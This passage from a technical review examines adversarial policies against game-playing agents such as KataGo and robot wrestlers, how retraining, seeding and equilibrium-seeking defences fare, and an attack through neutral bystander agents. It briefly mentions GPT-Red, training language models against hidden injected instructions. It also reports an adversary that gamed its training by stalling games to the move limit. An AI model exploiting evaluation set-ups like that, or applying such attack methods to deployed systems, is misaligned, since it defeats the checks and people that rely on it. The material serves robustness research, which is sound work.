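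A related public policy is an imperfect substitute for the deployed one. As Wang and colleagues trained their passing adversary longer against the final KataGo network, its win rate against a much earlier network fell from above 90 per cent to about 22 per cent. Their finished cyclic adversary, however, beat both networks. An attack trained on a public relative may therefore work on the deployed policy immediately, need further training or fail, and the deployer cannot know which without trying it.

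Developers can always see inside their own networks and most attackers cannot, so Casper and colleagues argue that their method helps defenders more than attackers, as long as developers use it before release. Keeping a network secret makes this testing more important, because independent researchers cannot examine the network themselves. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weaknesses before their trained adversaries did.

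## Retraining the victim against its attackers

A developer who finds an adversarial policy can freeze it and train the victim against it until the victim stops losing. The developer can then train a new adversary and repeat the process. This usually stops the attack that the victim trained against, but so far it has not stopped attackers that train again in the humanoid games, team pursuit or Go.

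### Why the rounds can go in circles

Let $\nu_0$ be the original victim and $\alpha_0$ the adversary that beats it. In round $n$, the developer first retrains the victim and then trains a new adversary:

$$\nu_n \approx \arg\max_{\nu}\left[(1-\lambda)\,A(\nu) - \lambda\,V(\alpha_{n-1},\nu)\right], \qquad \alpha_n \approx \mathrm{BR}(\nu_n).$$

Here $A(\nu)$ is the victim's average score against ordinary opponents, and $\lambda$ is the share of its training games played against the adversary. The victim also trains against ordinary opponents unless $\lambda = 1$. Both sides usually start each round from their previous weights, and neither reaches its exact optimum.

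These two steps don't guarantee that the victim's exploitability will fall. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors victim always plays rock and trains only against its latest adversary. The first adversary plays paper, so the victim switches to scissors. The next adversary plays rock, so the victim switches to paper. The third adversary plays scissors, and the victim goes back to rock. Each retrained victim wins every game against the adversary it trained against, then loses every game to the next one. Its exploitability stays at 1, the highest possible value.

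Keeping the old adversaries in the training games does not necessarily help. If the victim meets paper, rock and scissors equally often and trains for its average score, every policy breaks even, including always playing rock. Training then gives it no push towards a safer policy. The victim does better if it maximises its lowest score against any adversary on the list:

| Adversaries on the list | Victim's policy | Best new attack | Exploitability |
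|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Always scissors | Rock | 1 |
| Paper, rock | Paper 2/3, scissors 1/3 | Scissors | 2/3 |
| Paper, rock, scissors | Each 1/3 | None | 0 |

When the list contains only paper and rock, the victim gains an average of 1/3 of a point per game against either of them but loses 2/3 of a point per game to an adversary that plays scissors. It is safe only when the list includes all three moves. Nobody has a complete list for Go or simulated robotics, and each new entry requires a training run.

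Ma and colleagues similarly argue that, for teams, no theory shows that retraining brings the victim closer to a Nash equilibrium, so it may only replace one weakness with another. (PATROL, a defence for two-player games, aims to bring the victim closer to an equilibrium.) They retrained their predators for five rounds, and the adversarial prey remained effective. They describe this test only briefly, so it is weaker evidence than the Go experiments.

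Ma and colleagues also point out that even approximating an equilibrium among many agents is computationally hard. This is a good reason not to expect a few rounds of retraining to find one for large teams. It is a weaker explanation for failures in two-player zero-sum games, because linear programming can solve small ones efficiently.

### The runner's other weakness

Gleave and colleagues retrained two copies of the runner from *You Shall Not Pass*. One played only against the adversarial blocker that lies on the floor. The other played against either that adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random before each game. Both copies learned to deal with the known adversary, whose win rate fell from about 87 to about 10 per cent.

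The copy that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same weights for every situation, and nothing in the training games rewarded the runner for keeping its old skills. Mixed training reduced this loss, but the normal blocker still won 57 per cent of games against the mixed copy, up from 48 per cent against the original runner.

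Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against each copy. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first had. Like the first, they lay on the ground, but they tripped the runner, whereas the original adversary had made it fall without touching it. Gleave and colleagues take this change as a hopeful sign that retraining protects against attacks that rely on confusing the victim.

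However, the new adversaries also beat the original runner, which had never been retrained. The runner could already be tripped before retraining, which removed only the weakness that the first attacker found. More rounds of retraining might have removed the second weakness too, but Gleave and colleagues did not run them. They tested only one runner in one game, so their results cannot show how many such weaknesses a typical victim has.

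### Seeding KataGo's training games

After the cyclic attack was discovered, KataGo's developers instead added hand-written positions based on it to self-play training. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of self-play games started from these positions. KataGo played both sides, so it trained on both attacking and defending rings without facing the adversary itself. The share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as people playing Go online found other versions of the attack and the developers added those positions too.

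The method had worked before. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening, until the developers added positions from it to the training games. But an opening of that kind is a fairly definite sequence of moves, while an adversary can build a ring in many sizes, places and shapes.

According to Tseng and colleagues, KataGo retrained with seeding never lost to the original cyclic adversary. They then trained the adversary further against the retrained network, which raised the adversary's win rate from 0 to 92 per cent. This took 8 per cent of the computation used for the defence, and the new strategy was only a slight variant of the old one.

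That headline figure has no stated visit count. The table gives results at known search settings, each for an adversary trained against the listed network or a closely related one. The last column counts all of the adversary's training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from.

| KataGo network | Attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computation as share of victim's |
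|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before seeding | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

KataGo is superhuman at all these search settings. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 network surpasses the best human players at only 64 visits.

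#### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues started one adversary from an early version that had not yet learned to build rings, to encourage a new kind of attack. Against the December 2023 network, it learned to get KataGo to play a stone that lets the adversary capture two of KataGo's stones at once. KataGo can't capture one stone back right away, because that would recreate an earlier position on the board, which the rules forbid. The adversary uses its next move to save a surrounded group that should have died.

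The gift is a strange mistake because KataGo trained under the rule against repeating positions, and its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. KataGo would gain nothing from the gift even without the rule. A person could avoid the trap by connecting the threatened stones or playing elsewhere.

In one game described in *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless. A second gift at move 344 brought a large group back to life. A third at move 366 gave the adversary the lead, and it went on to win by 10.5 points.

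Training on ring positions did not create this flaw. After learning of the attack, KataGo's developer checked older networks and found that they also misjudged positions from the adversary's games. But the gift adversary won no games against the June 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits. The adversary seems to have learned to steer one victim into a mistake that several versions of KataGo could make. More search protects KataGo much better from this attack than from ring attacks, and the adversary's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits.

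Training the gift adversary required several manual corrections. At one stage it learned to prolong games until they reached the move limit, when the program would score an unfinished board, and it did this in 59 per cent of its games. Tseng and colleagues first counted such games as losses and then penalised them more heavily than ordinary losses, which stopped the behaviour. Without these corrections, the test might have ended with an adversary that exploited a flaw in the training set-up rather than in KataGo.

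#### Another patch and another ring

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions to KataGo's training games from the gift attack and from the ring attack on the December 2023 network. Both attacks failed against the May 2024 network. The ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits. KataGo also learned to resist this ring adversary faster than the original one, which it had needed several hundred million training steps to resist.

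Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had attacked the May 2023 network and trained it against the May 2024 network for another 293 GPU-days. It learned to make KataGo form a larger, more elongated ring, and it won 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training to save computation.

This adversary also won games against older networks. At 65,536 visits it won 35 per cent of games against the December 2023 network, more than the 27 per cent won by the adversary trained against that network. KataGo had therefore been vulnerable to the larger ring before the last patch, which fixed the shapes that the developer knew about but not this one.

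Seeding still helped KataGo somewhat. Ring attacks beat the seeded networks less often than the original adversary beat an unseeded KataGo using a million visits, even though the seeded networks searched far less. The adversary that attacked the December 2023 network also built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that fewer variants still worked. But the later networks also use a new design that plays better for the same amount of computation, so seeding may not account for all of the improvement.

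People can use some of these attacks too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten KataGo with the original trap, tried three of them against the December 2023 network without a computer's help during the games. The gift attack worked when KataGo used 1 visit, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The narrower ring attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. The larger ring, the newest attack, worked on his third attempt, even though KataGo used 4,096 visits.

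The May 2024 network is the most recent that Tseng and colleagues attacked. That month, KataGo's developers began releasing stronger networks with a larger design, which the attack software could not run without further engineering. The attack results therefore do not show whether continued seeding has fixed the weakness in those larger networks.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Seeding depends on someone noticing a new attack and recording positions from it. Tseng and colleagues also tested an automatic version, in which the victim played directly against an adversary and the two took turns training. They started with the June 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary and ran nine rounds.

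Tseng and colleagues had the victim play 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary, a far larger share than KataGo's developers had used. They chose this share after trying ten mixtures of training data. When self-play supplied 80 per cent of the data or less, the victim often became much weaker at ordinary Go. When it supplied 95 per cent or more, the victim learned to beat the adversary more slowly. They settled on 90 per cent of the data, which corresponds to 82 per cent of games because a self-play game supplies twice as much data on the victim's own choice of moves as a game against the adversary.

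The victim also kept training on games from every earlier round, which probably helped it keep its defenses against the old attacks. Although it became weaker in ordinary play, it was still clearly superhuman at 4,096 visits.

#### What the victim learned

At 256 visits, each retrained victim soon beat the previous adversary in more than 95 per cent of games. It usually beat all the earlier adversaries too, so it was not cycling between strategies like the rock-paper-scissors player. But it rarely reached a 100 per cent win rate, even though its opponent was bad at Go, and it remained vulnerable when it searched very little. In the last round, the victim won about 97 per cent of its training games throughout, while its win rate at 8 visits rose from 49 to 74 per cent.

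Almost all the computation went into finding attacks.

| Round | Retraining the victim (GPU-days) | Training the next adversary (GPU-days) | Most visits the victim used while the adversary trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
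| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

Training the adversaries took about 18 times as much compute as retraining the victim. Defending against a known attack therefore takes relatively little compute, but a developer who wants to stay ahead of attackers also needs the compute to search for new attacks.

#### Rounds that looked like success

The adversaries had more trouble from round 5 onwards, and those from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against victims that used 16 visits or more. If the experiment had ended after round 8, the defence might have appeared to be starting to work.

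The ninth adversary, which trained for longer than most of the others, won 59 per cent of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 512 visits. It also beat every earlier victim at 4,096 visits, including those that had looked robust. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked. The harder rounds may still mean that attacks took longer to find, but they are poor evidence that none existed.

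Small choices in how an adversary trained could have the same effect. In round 4, an adversary that moved straight to playing the new victim at 64 visits won only 3 per cent of games and showed no sign of improving. It made progress once the researchers lowered the starting point to 4 visits. They estimate that starting at 4 visits would have saved 420 GPU-days. A team with a smaller budget might have given up and reported that the victim was robust.

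Training the ninth adversary took 26 per cent of the computation used for its victim. That figure includes the original cyclic adversary and all eight adversaries in between, whose computation also counts towards the victim's total. The ninth round of attack alone took less than 4 per cent. An outside attacker would not have the intermediate adversaries to build on, so neither figure directly measures the computation needed for a new attack on the finished system.

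### Attacks from outside the nine rounds

To estimate how much computation an attack on the final victim takes, Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against that victim alone. The first won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits with less than 5 per cent of the victim's computation.

Like the gift adversary, this adversary started from an early version that did not use a ring, but it rediscovered the ring in training. It leads the victim to build a ring partly out of "bamboo joints", in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. A joint is normally secure because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the defender can connect through the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to split a joint. The victim connects, which fills the last empty point next to its own ring, and the adversary captures everything. The victim could have escaped by capturing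 any of several loose stones the adversary had left nearby.

The second adversary started from the finished cyclic attack and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits after only 211 more GPU-days of training. It opens by passing several times. When it plays black, this works only because a KataGo setting stops the victim from passing in reply and winning at once. Tseng and colleagues expect that without the setting, the adversary would have learned a different ring attack.

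Both attacks mostly failed when the victim searched more. At 4,096 visits, the first adversary won 4 per cent of games and the second 5 per cent. The original cyclic adversary, by contrast, had quickly learned to beat the original KataGo at high visit counts. The retrained victim was therefore harder to beat when it searched deeply. This would be a real obstacle for an attacker who can only train from the outside, at least with the computation used here.

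The ninth adversary's 42 per cent at 65,536 visits shows that attacks can succeed against high search. These two adversaries did not find such attacks, but they might have with more training. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly discovered a strategy that worked against deep search. The two new adversaries had stopped improving when their training ended, but Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether more training would have produced a similar jump.

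At lower search settings, retraining did not delay the first successful attack. The first outside adversary needed about 500 GPU-days to win more than 60 per cent of games at 256 visits, fewer than the original adversary needed to learn to exploit the original KataGo.

### Learning an attack without learning the rule

All nine adversaries in the iterated experiment used rings, but they varied the ring's size and position and, most of all, the group inside it. The second adversary built a very large inner group. The fourth to sixth first claimed an area of the board, then let the victim come in and cut part of it off. The ninth settled on a small diamond of stones, which the victim surrounded with a square.

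These differences hardly matter to a person. Capturing the inner group first still works against nearly all the ring attacks, and Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can make the right decision almost every time. The retrained networks learned to handle particular kinds of ring but did not reliably apply the same solution to new ones. They therefore failed the test of human robustness, even though they had trained on many games where spotting the ring decided the result.

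Nine rounds gave broader protection than seeding in one comparison. The ring adversary trained against the December 2023 network won only 5 per cent of games against the final iterated victim, while the ninth adversary won 36 per cent against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, without having trained against it. Practice against many rings thus helped the victim against at least one ring from outside the experiment, but not against the rings that new attackers designed for it.

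Adding search was also an inefficient defense. The defended networks needed a larger increase in search to beat the strongest adversaries, which lose to amateurs, than to beat a superhuman copy of themselves whose search stayed fixed.

Tseng and colleagues still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, because defending against each known attack takes so little compute. Collecting the attacks is difficult, so they suggest looking for faster ways to produce varied ones, including methods that disturb the network's internal activations during training instead of searching for a complete strategy in real games. Nobody knows how many attacks the collection would need. The attacks found in the nine rounds were variations on a single idea and would not have included the gift attack, which has nothing to do with rings.

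The attacker and the defender can also learn at the same time. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) did this with language models at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*, training a varied group of defenders against an attacker that hides malicious instructions in text. They report that this made the defenders more robust on tests held out from training, but that robustness "remains far from solved".

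## Training towards an equilibrium

Retraining protects a victim only against attacks that somebody has already found. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy would protect a victim more broadly, because it guarantees a minimum average score against every opponent, including one that an attacker trains after release. Researchers have proposed several ways to train towards an equilibrium, some with convergence proofs. The proofs depend on conditions that neural networks in large games do not meet, so for those games the evidence comes from attacks on the trained victims.

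### What the minimax inequality guarantees

If $(\alpha^*,\nu^*)$ is an equilibrium, no adversary can score more than $V^*$ against $\nu^*$. The victim gains whatever the adversary loses, so

$$-V(\alpha,\nu^*) \ge -V^* \quad \text{for all } \alpha.$$

This holds for all $\alpha$, so it does not matter how the attacker found its adversary, how long it trained or whether it has read the victim's weights. The attacker may even know the exact probability of each of the victim's actions, as long as it cannot predict which action will be sampled.

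Releasing a frozen policy means committing to it before the attacker chooses a response. This is a serious handicap for a predictable player, but not for the rock-paper-scissors player who chooses uniformly at random. The minimax theorem extends this to every finite two-player zero-sum game:

$$\min_\nu \max_\alpha V(\alpha,\nu) = \max_\alpha \min_\nu V(\alpha,\nu) = V^*.$$

The victim commits first in the left expression, and the adversary commits first in the middle one. The two are equal, so a victim that can randomise loses nothing by committing first.

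A policy close to equilibrium gives nearly the same protection as an exact equilibrium policy, because its worst score is $-V^* - \mathrm{Expl}(\nu)$. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) points out that the victim needs only its own half of the equilibrium. The other half is an unexploitable policy for the attacker, which is of no use to the defender.

The guaranteed score can still be low, since the rules of the game determine $V^*$. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *PATROL* that their defence cannot promise any particular win rate. When they trained both players of *You Shall Not Pass* with it, one player won only 24 per cent of games against the other. If that pair was close to an equilibrium, the weaker player was guaranteed a win rate of only about a quarter.

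### Training against the strongest of several opponents

PATROL trains $K$ victims and $K$ adversaries side by side. In each round, it does the following for every pair $(\alpha_k,\nu_k)$:

1. It finds which of the $K$ adversaries scores highest against $\nu_k$, and which of the $K$ victims does best against $\alpha_k$.
2. It trains $\nu_k$ against that strongest adversary, and $\alpha_k$ against that strongest victim, using proximal policy optimisation.
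3. It updates a network that estimates the expected score, using recorded games.

At the end, every victim plays every adversary, and the developer keeps the strongest policy on each side. Alternating retraining can cycle because each policy chases its latest opponent. PATROL instead tries to close the gap

$$E_k = \max_j V(\alpha_j,\nu_k) - \min_j V(\alpha_k,\nu_j).$$

The first term is the most that $\nu_k$ loses to any adversary in the group, and the second is the least that $\alpha_k$ gains from any victim in the group. At an equilibrium, both terms equal $V^*$, so the gap is zero.

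A gap of zero does not prove that the pair has reached an equilibrium. If every policy in the group plays rock, the gap is zero, yet paper beats them all. Further training would find paper in such a simple game, but it might miss the equivalent move in a large one. The convergence proof therefore assumes that $K$ is large enough for the group to contain a true best response to each policy, whereas the experiments used $K = 2$. This assumption is strong, since a true best response is what an attacker is looking for.

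Guo and colleagues claim that PATROL converges to within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium if the value function is smooth, whatever its shape, and the learning rate is suitably limited. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error in the estimated score, and halving it takes about four times as many recorded games. Part of the proof is doubtful, because it derives an inequality for one small update and then applies it to the whole distance between the current policy and the equilibrium. Such an inequality can fail over larger distances, as happens when training gets stuck at a local optimum.

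One of the paper's own test games shows the problem. Guo and colleagues used seven simple games with known equilibria, and PATROL reached the stated equilibrium in all of them. Self-play and its variants, along with an older method called fictitious play, settled on a fixed policy in at most 5 of 14 cases, counting each player separately. In the hardest game, one player picks $x$ to minimise

$$f(x,y) = x^3 - 9x^2 - 2y^2x^3$$

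and the other picks $y$ to maximise it, both between −50 and 50. The stated equilibrium is $x=6$, $y=0$, where $f=-108$. But if $y=0$, the first player could choose $x=-50$ and bring $f$ down to −147,500. With the formula and limits as printed, the point is only a local equilibrium, and by converging to it PATROL missed a far better move.

#### Results in larger games

PATROL did better against ordinary opponents than self-play did. The table shows how often previously released agents beat the players trained by each method. Each cell gives a figure for each of the game's two roles, in the same order.

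| Game | Released agents against self-play | Released agents against PATROL |
|---|---|---|
| *You Shall Not Pass* | 28%, 38% | 13%, 32% |
| *Kick and Defend* | 52%, 50% | 12%, 30% |
| *Sumo*, humanoids | 26%, 52% | 14%, 21% |
| *Sumo*, ants | 25%, 22% | 24%, 21% |
| Pong | 54%, 52% | 48%, 47% |

Guo and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, training new adversaries against each finished victim in these five games and in StarCraft II. They used Gleave and colleagues' attack and a second one that also rewarded the adversary for changing the victim's actions. Both kinds of adversary won less often against PATROL victims than against self-play victims, except in *Sumo* with ants, where there was no clear difference. Guo and colleagues also report that the adversaries trained against PATROL no longer behaved strangely.

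On average, the new adversaries never beat a PATROL victim more often than the opponent it had trained alongside did. This is expected near an equilibrium, and Guo and colleagues take it as confirmation of their guarantee. But it could also mean that the attacks were too weak. In *You Shall Not Pass*, the attackers trained for 30 million timesteps, and in Go some adversaries made little progress for a long time before finding a winning strategy.

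PATROL's advantage over self-play was modest in a version of *You Shall Not Pass* with extra rewards that made the game not exactly zero-sum. There, a third kind of attack won about 71 and 23 per cent of games against the two PATROL players, compared with 77 and 29 per cent against the corresponding self-play players.

PATROL's training time is fairly modest, at 41.5 hours in *You Shall Not Pass* compared with 24 for self-play. Guo and colleagues note that their guarantee does not cover turn-based games such as Go. This limitation applies to the proof for their training method, but the minimax inequality still holds for Go.

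### Letting the attacker learn faster

Liu and colleagues take a different approach, in which the attacker learns much faster than the victim. In the simplest version, the attacker computes a full best response to the current victim in every round, and the victim then takes one small step to reduce its loss:

$$\alpha_t = \mathrm{BR}(\nu_t), \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \nu_t - \eta\, \nabla_\nu V(\alpha_t,\nu_t),$$

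where $\eta$ is the victim's learning rate. If the step produces invalid probabilities, the algorithm moves them to the nearest valid ones.

The rock-paper-scissors victim from earlier plays rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. Its exploitability is 0.1, and the adversary's best response is paper. Against paper, rock loses a point and scissors gains one, so a step with $\eta = 0.05$ changes these probabilities to 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35 and reduces the victim's exploitability to 0.05. If the victim had instead switched to always playing scissors, its best response to paper, its exploitability would have risen to 1.

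The best response is now rock, and the next step takes the victim to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, which is just as exploitable. With $\eta$ fixed at 0.05, the victim circles the equilibrium without getting closer. It needs smaller steps to improve, which is why the theory makes the learning rate depend on the accuracy required.

Computing a full best response in every round is too slow in a large game. In the practical version, both sides take small steps, but the attacker has a much higher learning rate, so the attacker stays close to a best response while the victim changes slowly. Liu and colleagues call this timescale separation.

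The speed difference turns a contest between two learners into an ordinary optimisation problem. If the attacker is always near its best response, the victim is in effect minimising

$$\phi(\nu) = \max_\alpha V(\alpha,\nu) = V^* + \mathrm{Expl}(\nu),$$

which depends only on the victim's own policy. When both learn at the same speed, the victim instead reduces its loss to an opponent that is about to change. In rock-paper-scissors, Liu and colleagues tried four methods without timescale separation, and all failed to reach low exploitability. The version with an exact best response came close to zero.

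The victim could still get stuck at a local minimum of $\phi$. Liu and colleagues rule this out for tabular policies, which store a separate probability for each action in each state. For these policies, a limit on how much small changes can improve a player's score also limits how much any change can improve it, so a policy that small changes cannot improve is already as good as possible.

#### What the theorem covers

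Under the theorem, the victim's average exploitability over training comes within $\delta$ of the lowest possible value. The number of rounds needed is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, $1/\delta$, and two quantities that describe the length of the game and how hard it is to explore. Each of these conditions is a problem in a large game.

- **Number of states.** A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which gives up to $3^{361}$ arrangements, or about $10^{172}$. No computer could store a table with an entry for each.
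- **Starting positions.** The bound depends on how often play reaches a state compared with how often the game starts there. Go always starts from an empty board, so this ratio is infinite for every later position, and the bound becomes meaningless.
- **Accuracy.** In the version with two learning rates, the proof sets the victim's in proportion to $\delta^8$ and the attacker's to $\delta^4$. Halving $\delta$ then makes the victim's steps 256 times smaller and the attacker's 16 times smaller, and multiplies the number of rounds by about 1,000.
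- **Averaging.** Because the guarantee is for the average, the algorithm's output is a random choice among the versions of the victim produced during training. The final version could be worse than that average. Liu and colleagues say that known techniques could extend the result to the final version.

The theorem does not cover neural networks. In Kuhn poker, a tiny card game, Liu and colleagues could measure exploitability exactly. Training with an exact best response gave the lowest exploitability and the least variation between runs, and training with a large enough difference in learning rates did almost as well.

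In RoboSumo, a wrestling game between many-legged robots, exact measurement is impossible, so the evaluation used new attackers trained against the finished victims. These attackers did worse against victims trained with timescale separation than against those trained by self-play, fictitious play or adversarial training at a single speed. This is an adaptive attack, and the result supports the method in that game. But as with PATROL, a stronger attacker might have won more often.

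### Training against many opponents

Training against many opponents might make a victim less likely to learn a strategy that works against only one. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested this in two small games. The victim trains against $n$ opponents that have the same design and goal and differ only in their random starting weights. Training alternates between the opponents learning against a frozen victim and the victim learning against frozen opponents. Each agent gets the same amount of training, so the total is $n+1$ times as much as in self-play.

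The evaluation uses adaptive attacks throughout. For most settings, Czempin and Gleave trained five victims from different random starting points, then trained three new adversaries against each. They judged each victim by how long an adversary had to train before outperforming it. This is close to the measure of strength that Timbers and colleagues proposed, but it does not give the exploitability itself.

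In *Laser Tag*, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. All victims trained for 25 million timesteps, and adversaries needed fewer than 15 million on average to outperform the self-play victims. Czempin and Gleave also trained victims against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Adversaries generally needed longer to outperform victims trained with larger populations, though the results were noisy and each increase in size helped less. Against victims trained with 80 opponents, they needed almost twice as long as against self-play victims.

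Training with 80 opponents roughly doubles an attacker's work, but it takes about 2 billion timesteps in total, 81 times as many as self-play. Adversaries that kept training still beat the population-trained victims in the end. Against self-play victims, the adversaries' average score fell after 20 million timesteps, so self-play looked more robust by the end of the experiment. Czempin and Gleave suggest that training an adversary against a self-play victim may be less stable. A real attacker could keep the best version of its adversary, so the later decline would give self-play victims little protection.

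In the second game, *Simple Push*, fewer opponents were enough. One agent knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out by watching. Adversaries succeeded only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel that let each agent send any of 50 meaningless signals to the other. An optimal player would ignore these signals, but they could mislead the self-play victims. Training with two opponents made the victim clearly more robust, and 4, 8 or 16 brought no further gain. Adversaries then needed at least as much training as the victim to outperform it, and even with twice as much, their advantage was small.

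Czempin and Gleave suspect that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, which may have little to do with how many states it has. *Simple Push* allows only a handful of strategies. If they are right, a game with many states but few sensible strategies might need only a small population of opponents, but two games are too few to test the idea. The method also has no convergence proof, and opponents that differ only in their starting weights may all learn nearly the same strategy.

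#### Growing the population

A more systematic method is to add opponents one at a time, choosing each to exploit the current weaknesses. This is the idea behind policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a general scheme that Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *PoolFlip*, apply to computer security. It starts with a few policies for each side and repeats three steps:

1. Play the policies against one another and record the average scores in a table.
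2. Use the table to choose a mixture of policies for each side, such as an equilibrium of this smaller game.
3. Train a best response to the other side's mixture, and add it to the population.

Suppose the scheme always uses an equilibrium in the second step and an exact best response in the third. If neither side's best response improves on its mixture, the two mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. Otherwise, the population gains a new policy. A finite game has only finitely many non-random policies, so the process must eventually stop, though it might have to add nearly all of them first. When reinforcement learning supplies the best responses, failing to find an improvement may only mean the search was too weak.

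PoolFlip is based on FlipIt, a game in which an attacker and a defender secretly take control of a shared resource and lose some reward with each attempt. The PSRO defender earned an average reward of 31 against a set of scripted opponents, compared with 23 for a defender trained by repeated best responses. Against scripted opponents not seen in training, it earned 32, compared with 14. These results suggest that the PSRO defender copes better with unfamiliar opponents, but they do not measure its exploitability, because none of those opponents was trained to beat it. The minimax guarantee would not apply directly either, since attempts reduce both sides' rewards and the game is not zero-sum.

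### Are equilibria too hard to compute?

A common objection to all these methods is that computing an equilibrium is intractable, often with a reference to "PPAD-hardness". For finite two-player zero-sum games, this is wrong. If a table lists the payoffs $R(a,b)$, the victim's equilibrium policy solves a linear program:

$$\min_{\nu,\,v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_b \nu(b)R(a,b) \le v \;\text{ for every action } a,$$

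where $\nu$ must be a valid set of probabilities. Each constraint limits what the adversary can gain from one of its actions, and the program finds the lowest limit that works for all of them. Standard algorithms solve such programs in time polynomial in the size of the table. In a Markov game with $H$ steps, one can work backwards from the end and solve one program for each state at each step.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but known methods may have to follow an extremely long path to find one. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in the class, called PPAD-complete. Some team problems are NP-hard, which is a different standard of difficulty from PPAD-hardness.

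| Game | Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, zero-sum, payoffs in a table | Find an equilibrium | Polynomial time |
| Two-player zero-sum Markov game with $H$ steps | Find an equilibrium | Polynomial in $H$ and the numbers of states and actions |
| Two players, general-sum | Find any equilibrium | PPAD-complete |
| Three or more players, even if zero-sum | Closely approximate any equilibrium | PPAD-complete |
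| Team that randomises independently, against one adversary | Find the team's best guaranteed score | NP-hard |

Three-player zero-sum games are as hard to solve as general-sum games, because any two-player game becomes zero-sum if you add a third player who does nothing and absorbs the others' gains and losses. In a team game, the difficulty arises when teammates cannot coordinate their random choices. A team that shares all its observations and random draws can act as a single player, which reduces the game to the two-player case, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size. With five actions each, three predators have 125 joint actions, and ten have nearly 10 million.

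The obstacle in two-player Go or humanoid wrestling is therefore the size of the game. An algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states is no help when there are $10^{172}$ of them. Neural networks avoid storing a table of all the states, but the score is then no longer a simple function of the parameters being adjusted. Liu and colleagues cite a result that even a local equilibrium is hard to find for general functions of this kind. This worst-case result rules out a method that is efficient for every such function, but it does not show that Go in particular is hard to solve this way.

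### Where the two-player guarantee stops

Outside zero-sum games, even an exact equilibrium may not protect the victim. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. Each driver can keep left or right, and both score 1 if they choose the same side and −10 if they crash. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, because neither driver gains by changing sides alone. But an attacker driving the other car may be willing to crash, which also gives the victim −10. In a zero-sum game, any score that an opponent gives up goes to the victim, but here a crash lowers both scores.

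The victim could instead prepare for the worst case. Liu and colleagues treat the contest between attacker and victim as zero-sum, whatever the original game was, with an attacker whose only aim is to lower the victim's score. Choosing a side at random then guarantees the victim an average of −4.5 against any driver. But the victim also averages −4.5 against an ordinary driver who keeps left, when it could have scored 1.

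Their model is a compromise in which the attacker controls the other agent only part of the time. Suppose the attacker controls the other car with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise a normal driver controls it and keeps left. A victim that always keeps left then scores at least $1 - 11\epsilon$ on average, which is the best possible guarantee when $\epsilon$ is below 1/2. The developer has to estimate $\epsilon$ in advance, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low.

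#### An attack through a bystander

Third parties create a different gap in this defence. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an attacker that controls agents with no part in the victim's task, such as neutral soldiers near a StarCraft battle or other cars on the road. The other agents all keep fixed policies, so the attacker can again treat them as part of its environment.

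Because the attacker does not know the victim's reward, it rewards its own agents for signs that the victim is failing, such as damage or delay. It also cannot see the whole state, so it trains a recurrent network to estimate this reward at each step from what its agents observe. At the end of each episode, the attacker finds out whether the victim completed its task and computes a score based on the result. It trains the network so that the estimates for the episode add up to that score.

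| Task | Victim's success rate without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one colossus against 30 zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, mixed squads of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway, three victim cars | 100% | 12% |
| Road junction, one victim car | 72% | 28% |

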